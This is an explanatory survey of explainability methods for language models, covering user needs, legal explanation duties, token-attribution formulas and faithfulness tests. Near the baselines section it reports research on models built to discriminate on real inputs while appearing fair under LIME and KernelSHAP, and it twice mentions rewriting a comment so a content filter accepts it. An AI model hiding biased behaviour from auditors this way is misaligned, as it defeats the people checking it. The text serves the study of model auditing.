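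Liao and Vaughan report similar needs from an earlier study of tools that write code. People mainly wanted explanations to help them write better prompts. Explanations of what the model can do in general, and of how changing the prompt would change the result, seemed more useful to them than explanations of why it produced a particular output.

The developer could ask the assistant itself what would change its answer, but the reply may not be something anyone can rely on. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate this with an imagined clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic first uses a simple score, in which each item in brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not:

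$$s = 1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG}) + 1.0\,(\text{raised troponin}) + 0.5\,(\text{over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

A clinic gives early appointments to patients with a score of at least 2. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone can see that the troponin result changed the decision. The clinic later gives the same information to a chatbot. When a doctor asks whether a normal troponin result alone would change its recommendation, the chatbot answers that this depends on the overall picture.

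Staff could still change that one fact and run the chatbot again, preferably several times. That would show whether the answer changes for this patient, but it wouldn't give them a rule for the next one, and neither would a fine-tuned BERT. The example therefore illustrates the difference between a simple formula and a neural network better than the difference between small and large language models.

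An auditor might ask whether an assistant gives worse financial advice to people with foreign-sounding names. The auditor can't learn this from an explanation of one reply, because the question is about how the model behaves across many situations. They could instead send the model thousands of prompts that differ only in the name and compare the replies. Liao and Vaughan would call the result functional understanding (knowing what a model does), as opposed to mechanistic understanding (knowing how it works).

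The auditor needs a mechanistic explanation to judge how the model will behave in situations that the test didn't cover. The model's generality makes this explanation harder to provide. Liao and Vaughan raise the possibility that a large language model uses different internal processes for different tasks. If so, an explanation of how it handles names in financial advice may not hold for medical advice, and the auditor would need a separate explanation for each.

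People can have more questions about a single decision than one explanation can answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed interview participants several kinds of explanation, along with four questions that people might expect an explanation to answer. No single explanation could correctly answer all four. People may mistakenly use the one they have for all their questions. The writer of the removed comment might see "shot" highlighted and conclude that deleting the word would be enough, but the filter might remove the new version too.

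Explanations also have to be usable. *ELIA*, a tool that displays several analyses of a language model, includes a heat map of token scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that 18 computer science students gave the heat map the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5. They rated pages about the model's internal workings higher, but the study tested only one interface, and a better design might have changed the order.

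### Legal duties to explain a decision

Some people are legally entitled to an explanation. In the United States, lenders that turn down a credit application must give the specific, principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough, according to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). A circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), confirmed that this holds even for lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, which the circular only interpreted. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for employment or education. The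 organisation that makes the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III, but not this right, which is in Chapter IX according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It is unclear how much people can use the right before 2 December 2027, because the postponed rules for classifying these systems as high-risk only start to apply then, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Both the US and EU duties concern the decision and its effect on a person, so they don't depend on the model's size. A rejected borrower needs a local explanation whether the lender used a small classifier or a large language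 model, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

### What researchers build and what practitioners use

Researchers seldom check their methods against needs like these. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, held between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. Eleven percent, possibly including some of the same papers, formally defined explainability.

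Concepts were the most common topic, at 31%. These papers try to explain a model through ideas that people recognise, such as "animal", and include much of the work on finding features in a model's activations. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19% and feature attribution for 18%. A paper could count towards more than one topic.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also looked at papers from two more specialised conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, to see whether these trends held there. Of the 108 papers from the language conference, ACL 2025, only 9% were about attribution, while 27% were about mechanistic interpretability. User studies were more common, at 20%.

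The language model recorded what the papers claim, which may differ from what the researchers did. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The small gap between mechanistic interpretability and attribution is therefore unreliable, but the gap between new methods and user studies is far too large for such errors to explain.

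Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on finished models. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, using 16 different techniques among them. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust (20 people each), followed by debugging (18). Only three people mentioned compliance with regulations.

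Fifteen people (44.1%) said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and just as many had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Thirteen struggled to fit explanations into their existing work. Ten lacked the computing resources or data that the methods required.

Fifteen people checked whether an explanation was correct by comparing it with expert knowledge, which was the most common method. This mainly tests plausibility, and it can lead people to reject an explanation that faithfully shows the model taking a shortcut. Twelve people used a quantitative measure, and four ran a user study. Eight either didn't check or assumed that explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

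Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. The sample is also small, with 24 respondents from academia and six from industry.

The published answers aren't broken down by type of model, so they don't show whether attribution was more useful for small classifiers than for large language models. When asked why they had picked their particular method, 18 people said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only ten said rigorous research supported it, so attribution's popularity isn't strong evidence of its quality.

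## How each word of an input is given a score

Attribution methods all produce one number per token, but they do not all measure the same thing. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what a method compares the input with and what it treats as an absent word.

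Two words are enough to show this. Let $a$ be 1 if the word "not" is present and 0 if it isn't, let $b$ do the same for "good", and suppose that a toy classifier computes sentiment as

$$f(a,b)=-0.5a+2b-3.5ab$$

Empty text scores 0, "not" scores −0.5, "good" scores 2 and "not good" scores −2. The separate scores for "not" and "good" add up to 1.5, so the remaining −3.5 is an interaction, which contributes only when both words are present.

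In a real classifier, $f$ is often a label's logit, the raw score before softmax turns it into a probability. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that explains logits by default, because softmax makes each label's probability depend on the scores of all the other labels.

### Removing a word or changing it slightly

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, removes one word at a time and records how much the output changes:

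$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ without word }i)$$

Deleting "not" changes the toy score from −2 to 2, so "not" gets −4. Deleting "good" changes it from −2 to −0.5, so "good" gets −1.5. Each number correctly describes the effect of a deletion, but they add up to −5.5, while the phrase scores −2. This happens because each deletion also removes the interaction between the two words, so the interaction's −3.5 is counted twice.

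The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a closed model that returns a probability or another number. An input of $n$ tokens requires $n+1$ runs, one on the full text and one for each deleted token.

Gradient times input replaces the deletion with a very small change. It multiplies each input number by the slope of the output at that point:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

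For "not good", the slope for $a$ is −0.5 − 3.5 = −4 and the slope for $b$ is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, the same as the leave-one-out scores. They match because the toy function is a straight line in each variable when the other stays fixed. A transformer isn't linear in this way, so its slopes and leave-one-out scores can differ. Each token in a transformer is also represented by a vector, so the method multiplies each number in the vector by its own slope and adds up the products.

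Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ to show how badly a slope can misstate a feature's effect. Going from $x=0$ to $x=1$ raises the output by 0.993, but by then the curve has flattened and its slope is only 0.034. Gradient times input would therefore give the feature a score of only 0.034. The method's advantage is that it needs only one ordinary run of the model (a forward pass) and one backward pass to compute the gradients, but it requires access to the weights.

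### Averaging over partial inputs

Integrated gradients deals with flat spots by averaging the slope along a straight path from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, both $a$ and $b$ equal $\alpha$ along the path. The slope for "not" is $-0.5-3.5\alpha$, which averages −2.25. The slope for "good" is $2-3.5\alpha$, which starts at 2, turns negative about 57% of the way along and averages +0.25. These averages are the two words' scores, and they sum to −2, the difference between the model's outputs for the phrase and the baseline. This property is called completeness and holds for every differentiable model. A computer approximates the integral in steps, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass.

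Shapley values, the idea from game theory behind SHAP, date from 1953. Here the players are words. One starts with no words, adds them one by one and notes how much each changes the score, then averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is the set of words already present, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. In the toy example, "not" changes the score by −0.5 if it comes first and by −4 if it comes second, for an average of −2.25. "Good" changes it by +2 if it comes first and by −1.5 if it comes second, for an average of +0.25.

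Shapley values give the same scores here as integrated gradients, because both methods split the product $ab$ evenly. But for the function $a^2b$ with both inputs at 1, Shapley values give each input one half, while integrated gradients gives $a$ two thirds and $b$ one third.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. They sum to the total, are equal for interchangeable words, are zero for a word that never changes anything, and, when two models are added together, each word's scores are added too. This is a strong argument for them, but the proof takes $v$ as given, and one still has to define the model's output for a text with missing words.

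Computing exact Shapley values for an input of $n$ tokens takes $2^n$ runs of the model, which is more than a million runs for 20 tokens. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible for inputs longer than that. SHAP is the common name for a family of methods that mostly approximate the values.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with some words missing and fits a surrogate $g$ to the results. It chooses the $g$ that minimises

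$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is an altered text, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to texts that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ is again the penalty for complexity. If $g$ is linear, its slopes are the word scores.

The toy example has only four possible texts. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit has slopes of −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good", the same as the Shapley values. But its intercept is 0.875, so it predicts −1.125 for "not good" instead of −2. The fit is off by 0.875 on all four texts, a quarter of the size of the interaction between the two words, because adding two word scores cannot reproduce that interaction.

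The weights also affect the scores. If they fall off so steeply that the empty text hardly counts, the surrogate can fit the other three texts almost perfectly. Its slopes then approach the leave-one-out scores of −4 and −1.5, and its prediction for the empty text approaches 3.5, although the true score is 0. A LIME user can therefore get either set of scores from the same model, depending on the neighbourhood size setting.

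KernelSHAP, a SHAP method, runs the same kind of regression with particular weights and requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on the empty text and the full text. Fitting the surrogate to all $2^n$ texts gives the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of these texts, so the scores vary somewhat from run to run.

LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, but they need many of them. Poché and colleagues say that an attribution typically takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations. Some researchers use far more. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 samples per explanation. With that many samples, LIME took 3.9 seconds and SHAP 11.6 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for integrated gradients.

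### Dividing the output inside the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. In a linear layer, each number receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is a number in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to $z_j$ above, and $R$ is the relevance, or share of the output. Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the share that goes to the network's constant terms.

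Attention complicates this because it multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. The usual version of LRP for transformers treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values.

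In the toy example, the words' scores depend on how the product $ab$ is divided between them. If "not" is treated as the constant, "good" receives the whole −3.5, and the scores are −0.5 for "not" and −1.5 for "good". If "good" is treated as the constant, the scores are −4 for "not" and +2 for "good". Splitting the −3.5 equally gives −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good". Each pair sums to −2, so the sum can't be used to choose between them.

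Both versions take one forward and one backward pass, and both need access to the network's internals and rules written for its architecture. Arras and colleagues made this easier by showing that small changes to the forward computation that don't alter its output turn gradient times input into LRP or AttnLRP. On BERT-base, their approach ran AttnLRP nearly twice as fast as an earlier toolbox.

ALTI-Logit uses two forward passes instead. Each transformer layer adds something to a token's vector, so the method can split the final logit into what each layer's attention and feed-forward network added. It traces the attention part back to the input tokens but does not split the feed-forward part among them.

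DecompX, from Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, divides every vector by input token and keeps the parts separate all the way up:

$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

The vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is a sum of $n$ vectors, one for each input token $k$. Attention is easy to handle because it only multiplies these parts by weights and adds them up. The feed-forward network is harder because it is non-linear. DecompX replaces the curve of the network's activation function with a straight line through zero and the point that the model reached, which keeps the total exact but makes the division among tokens an approximation. The classification layer then turns the parts into scores for or against each label. This method takes more computation, since a text of 20 tokens needs 400 vectors per layer instead of 20.

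The best of these methods can differ from model to model. Arras and colleagues had models choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with ALTI-Logit. On GPT-2 small, it was in 71% with AttnLRP and 87% with ALTI-Logit. The same method also did better than the other on a larger model from each family, so the ranking followed the family rather than the size, which Arras and colleagues could not explain.

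### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights can be used as a starting point for word scores, since the model already computes them in its forward pass. BERT-base computes 144 sets of them, one for each attention head in each layer, so they don't directly give one score per word. Attention rollout combines the layers by averaging each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix, then multiplying the results together. The identity matrix represents the part of a token's vector that skips the attention step.

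Modarressi and colleagues explain why this loses information. A token can have a large attention weight but a tiny value vector, in which case it contributes little. Rollout also reduces the whole effect of one token on another to a single number at every layer, and it ignores the feed-forward networks and the classification layer. Since attention weights are never negative, they can't show whether a word counted for or against a label, so an attention map can't give "not" and "good" opposite signs.

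In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights could often lead to nearly the same prediction. They argued that if a model would have called a review negative whether it attended to "not" or to "the", its attention to "not" can't be the reason for the label. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. They treated attention as one plausible explanation and proposed tests of whether a given attention pattern is plausible under the model.

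The main disagreement is whether an alternative set of weights counts as evidence if the model would never have learned it. Jain and Wallace's result is a good reason not to read the weights as *the* explanation of a prediction, but it doesn't show that they are uninformative. The experiments in both papers mainly used recurrent networks, an older design, with a single attention layer. The weights are harder to interpret in a transformer, because from the second layer on they apply to vectors that already mix information from several words. Sarpong and Commey regard the dispute as unsettled and attention as a partial attribution at best.

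| Method | What it needs | Runs for $n$ tokens | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | $n+1$ | −4 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | One forward, one backward | −4 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Gradients | Often 20–300 forward and backward | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | $2^n$ | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |
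| LIME, equal weights | Outputs | One per sample | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2, plus an intercept of 0.875 |
| LRP, "not" as the constant | Internals | One forward, one backward | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| AttnLRP | Internals | One forward, one backward | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |
| DecompX | Internals | One enlarged forward pass | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Attention weights | Internals | One forward | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

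### What the scores leave out

All the methods in the table give correct results for "not good", but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how deleting a word changes the score, while Shapley values divide the score of −2 between the two words. Someone rewriting a comment so that a filter accepts it needs to know the effect of a deletion. Shapley values of +0.25 for "good" and −2.25 for "not" would mislead them into thinking that deleting "not" leaves a score of 0.25, when the actual score is 2.

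A second toy model, $g(a,b)=-2.25a+0.25b$, has no interaction between its inputs. For the phrase "not good", Shapley values and integrated gradients still give exactly the same scores for $g$ as for $f$. But in $f$, "good" is a strongly positive word that "not" reverses, while in $g$ it is nearly neutral. The scores therefore can't show whether "not" reverses "good", which is what most readers would want to know about a phrase with a negation.

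Some methods therefore score pairs of words as well. The Shapley–Taylor index, limited to pairs, gives −0.5 to "not", 2 to "good" and −3.5 to the two together, which recovers the toy function completely. Pair scores are impractical to read for longer texts, because 300 tokens form 44,850 pairs.

A better formula can't fully remove the problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a basic form of faithfulness. They advise against treating a disagreement between two methods as evidence about the model unless both used the same baseline, definition of an absent word, and sampling or path.

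### Transformers are not additive models

The toy function was written to include an interaction, but Leemann and colleagues prove that some interaction between tokens is unavoidable in a transformer. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and adds up the weights. A transformer can't compute such a function, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

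The proof uses a text that repeats one word. Suppose the input is "perfect" $k$ times. All the tokens have the same key, so softmax gives each an attention weight of $1/k$. They also have the same value vector $v$, and attention therefore outputs

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v$$

The result doesn't depend on $k$. Every vector that leaves the layer is the same whether the input is one "perfect" or ten, so the outputs of later layers and the final classifier are the same too. An additive model's output would change with each added "perfect" unless the word's weight were zero. The argument also applies to decoders, because a token that attends only to itself and earlier tokens still takes an average of identical vectors.

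The proof leaves out position information, which real transformers have and could in principle use to count words. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size can't undo the averaging for every possible text. They also treat BERT's special first token as an ordinary one. In a real BERT, that token gets a smaller share of the attention in longer texts, so the output can change somewhat with length. The claim about real models therefore depends on experiments as well as the proof.

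In one experiment, a four-layer BERT gave both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" a score of 2.5. It gave "worst" −2.6, "worst worst" −2.5, and "worst perfect" 0.0. An additive model that fits the first four texts misses the last one by 2.6. In another experiment, the researchers created training data from ten words with fixed weights, so the correct score for a text was the sum of its words' weights. Simple fully connected networks learned this fairly well, but transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared. SHAP then overestimated the weight of "perfect" in short texts and underestimated it in long ones.

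They propose a surrogate that imitates the averaging, SLALOM, short for softmax-linked additive log odds model. It gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

$F$ is the log odds of the positive label. A token's value is the score it would get on its own, and its importance sets how much it counts relative to other tokens. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importance, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0. A word like "the" can have a positive value but such low importance that any other word outweighs it.

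SLALOM needs only the model's outputs. If a model follows the formula exactly, $2m-1$ runs are enough to find both numbers for $m$ different tokens. Leemann and colleagues use thousands of samples instead, because the minimal procedure is numerically unstable. When they removed up to ten random words from real reviews, a version of SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

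SLALOM still can't represent "not good". The surrogate's output is a weighted average of the token values, so if "not" alone scores −0.5 and "good" alone scores 2, the phrase must score between those two values and can't score −2. SLALOM can represent one word reducing another's influence, but not reversing its effect. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

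The proof already applies to a transformer with one layer, which matters for comparing small and large models. The experiments on synthetic data used BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with 1 to 12 layers. A linear surrogate fitted 12-layer BERT worse than one-layer BERT, but slightly better than six-layer BERT. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to a few larger models. They checked whether its scores for a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters match the words that people consider important, and they used GPT-4o to show that the method can run on a closed model. Non-additivity is therefore a reason to be careful with token scores for any transformer, but it can't by itself explain why they would work on BERT and fail on GPT-4.

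The result also doesn't make token scores useless on either, because a local explanation only has to hold for small variations of one text. How well a sum of scores fits those variations depends on the sentence. The fit is likely to be worse for a sentence with a negation than for one that lists a film's good points.

### Baselines and unnatural text

Every score that compares the input with something else depends on what that something is. In the toy example, integrated gradients used a baseline of zero, meaning that neither word is present. If the baseline is "good" alone, only $a$ changes along the path, and the scores become −4 for "not" and 0 for "good". If the baseline is "not" alone, the scores become 0 for "not" and −1.5 for "good". Each pair correctly divides the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for that baseline. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider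 this dependence correct, but object when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the scores as the only right ones.

Text has no obvious neutral baseline for integrated gradients. A vector of zeros doesn't represent any word, and neither do the points halfway between it and a real word's vector, so the method computes slopes at inputs the model never received in training. One can instead use a padding or mask token, or average over baselines from real texts. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because users typically have no correct answer to tune such a choice against.

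Deletion has a similar problem because it can leave ungrammatical text. Removing "film" from "The film was not bad" leaves "The was not bad", and a large change in the output could come from the loss of "film" or from the broken grammar. LIME and SHAP remove many words at once, which produces even stranger text. Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the sentence's length, but sentiment classifiers are normally fine-tuned on examples without mask tokens.

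One remedy is to fill the gap with words that fit the context, for example from another language model. This keeps the text natural, but the scores then also depend on the second model, and their meaning changes. Suppose that "not" and "good" appear together in half the training texts and that neither appears in the other half. The average score is then −1. Either word implies the other, so the expected score becomes −2 as soon as one of them is known. Shapley values based on these expected scores give each word −0.5, half the difference between −2 and the average of −1. They measure how knowing each word changes the expected score in texts like these, whereas the earlier −2.25 and +0.25 measure how the function's output changes when someone inserts the words one by one. Researchers disagree about which to prefer.

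Unnatural inputs also make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe work in which researchers built models that discriminated on real data but not on the kind of altered inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP produce. The explanations showed no discrimination, because the methods had mostly measured the models' behaviour on inputs that no real user would send.

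## Why word scores suit small classifiers, and how well they do there

Word scores have the same basic problems on every transformer, yet researchers often recommend them for small text classifiers. An early example of their success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers trained a classifier to tell posts in an online discussion group about Christianity from posts in one about atheism. It labelled 94% of the test posts correctly, which would have satisfied most potential users.

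LIME's scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. When the researchers tried the classifier on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, little better than guessing. They also trained a version without many of the misleading words. It did better on the web pages, at 69.0%, but worse on the test posts, at 88.6%, so choosing between the two versions by test accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one.

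This classifier wasn't a language model. It was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and it ignored word order. But the argument for using word scores on fine-tuned models such as BERT has the same five premises:

- The classifier has one fixed output to explain.
- Most of the evidence for that output is in a short input.
- The model is cheap to run and open to inspection.
- The person who wants an explanation asks "why this label?"
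- Someone can act on the answer by fixing the data, retraining the model or overruling it.

Of all these conditions, only the price of running the model depends directly on its size.

### How far the premises hold

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, so it is fairly clear which number the word scores should explain, though some choice remains when there are more than two labels. In an example from Poché and colleagues, a BERT classifier with six emotion labels classifies "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, mainly because of "thrilled". That word explains well why the label is joy rather than sadness, but it may not explain why the label is joy rather than love, since it could raise the score of both.

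The texts are often short. The film-review snippets in SST-2, which Devlin and colleagues used to test BERT on sentiment, average about 20 tokens. People also largely agree on which words matter in them. For *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) had two people check the important words in 195 snippets, and their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For hate speech, three annotators reached only 0.46.

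But a small model can also have long inputs. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. One contains clinical trial reports that average 4,761 tokens, and the researchers couldn't run BERT on them. The input text doesn't contain the whole explanation either. LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", but finding out why requires counting the word in the training data.

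Small models take little compute to run, which makes methods like LIME practical. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction in less than three seconds on a laptop, although the classifier in that case was a set of decision trees. But small models aren't always open to inspection. A company might offer a small spam filter as an online service that returns only "spam" or "not spam". Outsiders then learn something from deleting a word only if the label changes.

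Word scores can explain a label only if the reason for it is in the words. Poché and colleagues describe an imaginary engineer debugging an emotion classifier whose predictions are often wrong, even though the highlighted words look plausible. The engineer eventually discovers that different data sources used different numbers for the same emotions, which no word score could have revealed.

### Fixing a classifier with word scores

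The premise that someone can act on the answer has the most direct experimental support. Ribeiro and colleagues showed paid online workers explanations from both versions of the newsgroup classifier and asked which version would do better in the real world. The workers knew a little about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each saw up to six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each. There were 100 people in each condition, and they were generally good at picking the better version.

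People did much better when the researchers chose documents that together covered the classifier's most important words than when they chose documents at random. A single explanation can mislead. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes a classifier that separates posts on cryptography from posts on electronics. For one post, LIME repeatedly highlighted "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the researchers considered relevant, but for another it highlighted only uninformative words.

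Even in the first post, the classifier may be relying partly on a shortcut. Netcom was an internet provider, and Sternlight looks like a surname. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that newsgroup classifiers pick up the names of frequent posters. A reader who doesn't recognise the names could easily mistake them for technical terms.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers to mark words that the worse classifier should ignore. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers, over three rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

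It is harder to remove a word's influence from a transformer, which also uses the words around it. Researchers can instead retrain the model with an extra penalty, a technique known as explanation regularisation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_i-t_i|$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. In the second term, $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$, and $t_i$ is the score people want it to have, which is 1 for an important word and 0 for an unimportant one. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

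*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) builds this technique into a debugging tool. The user looks at a training example with its word scores and clicks on a word that should count for more or less, and the tool then retrains the model. The researchers tested it on BigBird-Base, an encoder for longer texts, trained on SST-2. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.7% on SST-2, and from 82.0% to 94.5% on full-length film reviews, a kind of text absent from its training data.

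The researchers simulated the user feedback in this experiment with words that people had marked earlier. The accuracy before feedback may also have been unusually low. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of model on the same dataset three times without feedback. Its accuracy on the film reviews averaged 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With feedback, it averaged 95.5%, a gain less than half as large as in the XMD experiment.

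Results for hate speech were mixed. Classifiers often treat the name of a group, such as "muslims", as a sign of hate speech however the writer uses it. Lee and colleagues used a penalty to push the scores of such names towards zero in examples that the classifier had labelled correctly. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.1% on one unfamiliar dataset, but on another it fell from 64.5% to 62.3%, or to 59.3% with a different form of the penalty. Group names may carry some real information about whether a comment is hateful, which this method would also remove.

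Joshi and colleagues found no significant improvement on the kind of data the models had trained on, but they did find benefits on unfamiliar data. Workers took about 110 seconds to mark the important words in a snippet whose label they already knew, compared with 141 seconds to label a new one. On average, half an hour of marking words helped about as much as 24 hours of adding labels. When 48 hours were available, extra labels helped more.

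These experiments don't show that people learned anything from the explanations. The annotators marked words without seeing the model's scores, and Joshi and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the marked words with a general list of sentiment words, reaching 95.8% accuracy on the film reviews. So telling a model which words matter helps, but people can do this without first finding out which words it uses.

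*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora et al., 2022) tested more directly what people learn from explanations. Crowd workers edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident that they were genuine or fake. With a linear classifier, people who had seen its word weights during practice did better than people who had seen no explanation. With a BERT classifier, popular kinds of local word scores gave no such advantage, but the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT across many reviews did help. Local scores can therefore fail to teach people how a small transformer behaves, even when a simple global explanation succeeds.

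### Testing faithfulness by removing words

Explanations are easy to check when the model is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained linear classifiers and decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. Nobody can tell which words a BERT classifier used by reading the model, so researchers usually delete words and see how the prediction changes.

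DeYoung and colleagues define two measures for this. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability of the predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale, meaning the words that the explanation marks as important. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much deleting the marked words lowers the probability. A high value suggests that those words mattered. Sufficiency measures how much keeping only the marked words lowers it, so a low value is better.

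If the toy classifier's score of −2 for "not good" is the logit for "positive", the probability of "negative" is 0.88 for "not good", 0.62 for "not" alone, 0.12 for "good" alone and 0.50 for an empty text.

| Words marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 | 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26 |
| "good" | 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26 | 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 |
| both | 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 |

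Comprehensiveness is twice as high for "not" as for the whole phrase, because deleting only "not" reverses the meaning, while deleting both words leaves the classifier undecided. The whole phrase is the better explanation by sufficiency, and most readers would agree. The two measures therefore rank the explanations differently even when the text has two words and the formula behind the prediction is known.

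Redundant words cause another problem. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for a positive label, deleting one may barely change the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this with decision trees, where removing one word at a time often had no effect.

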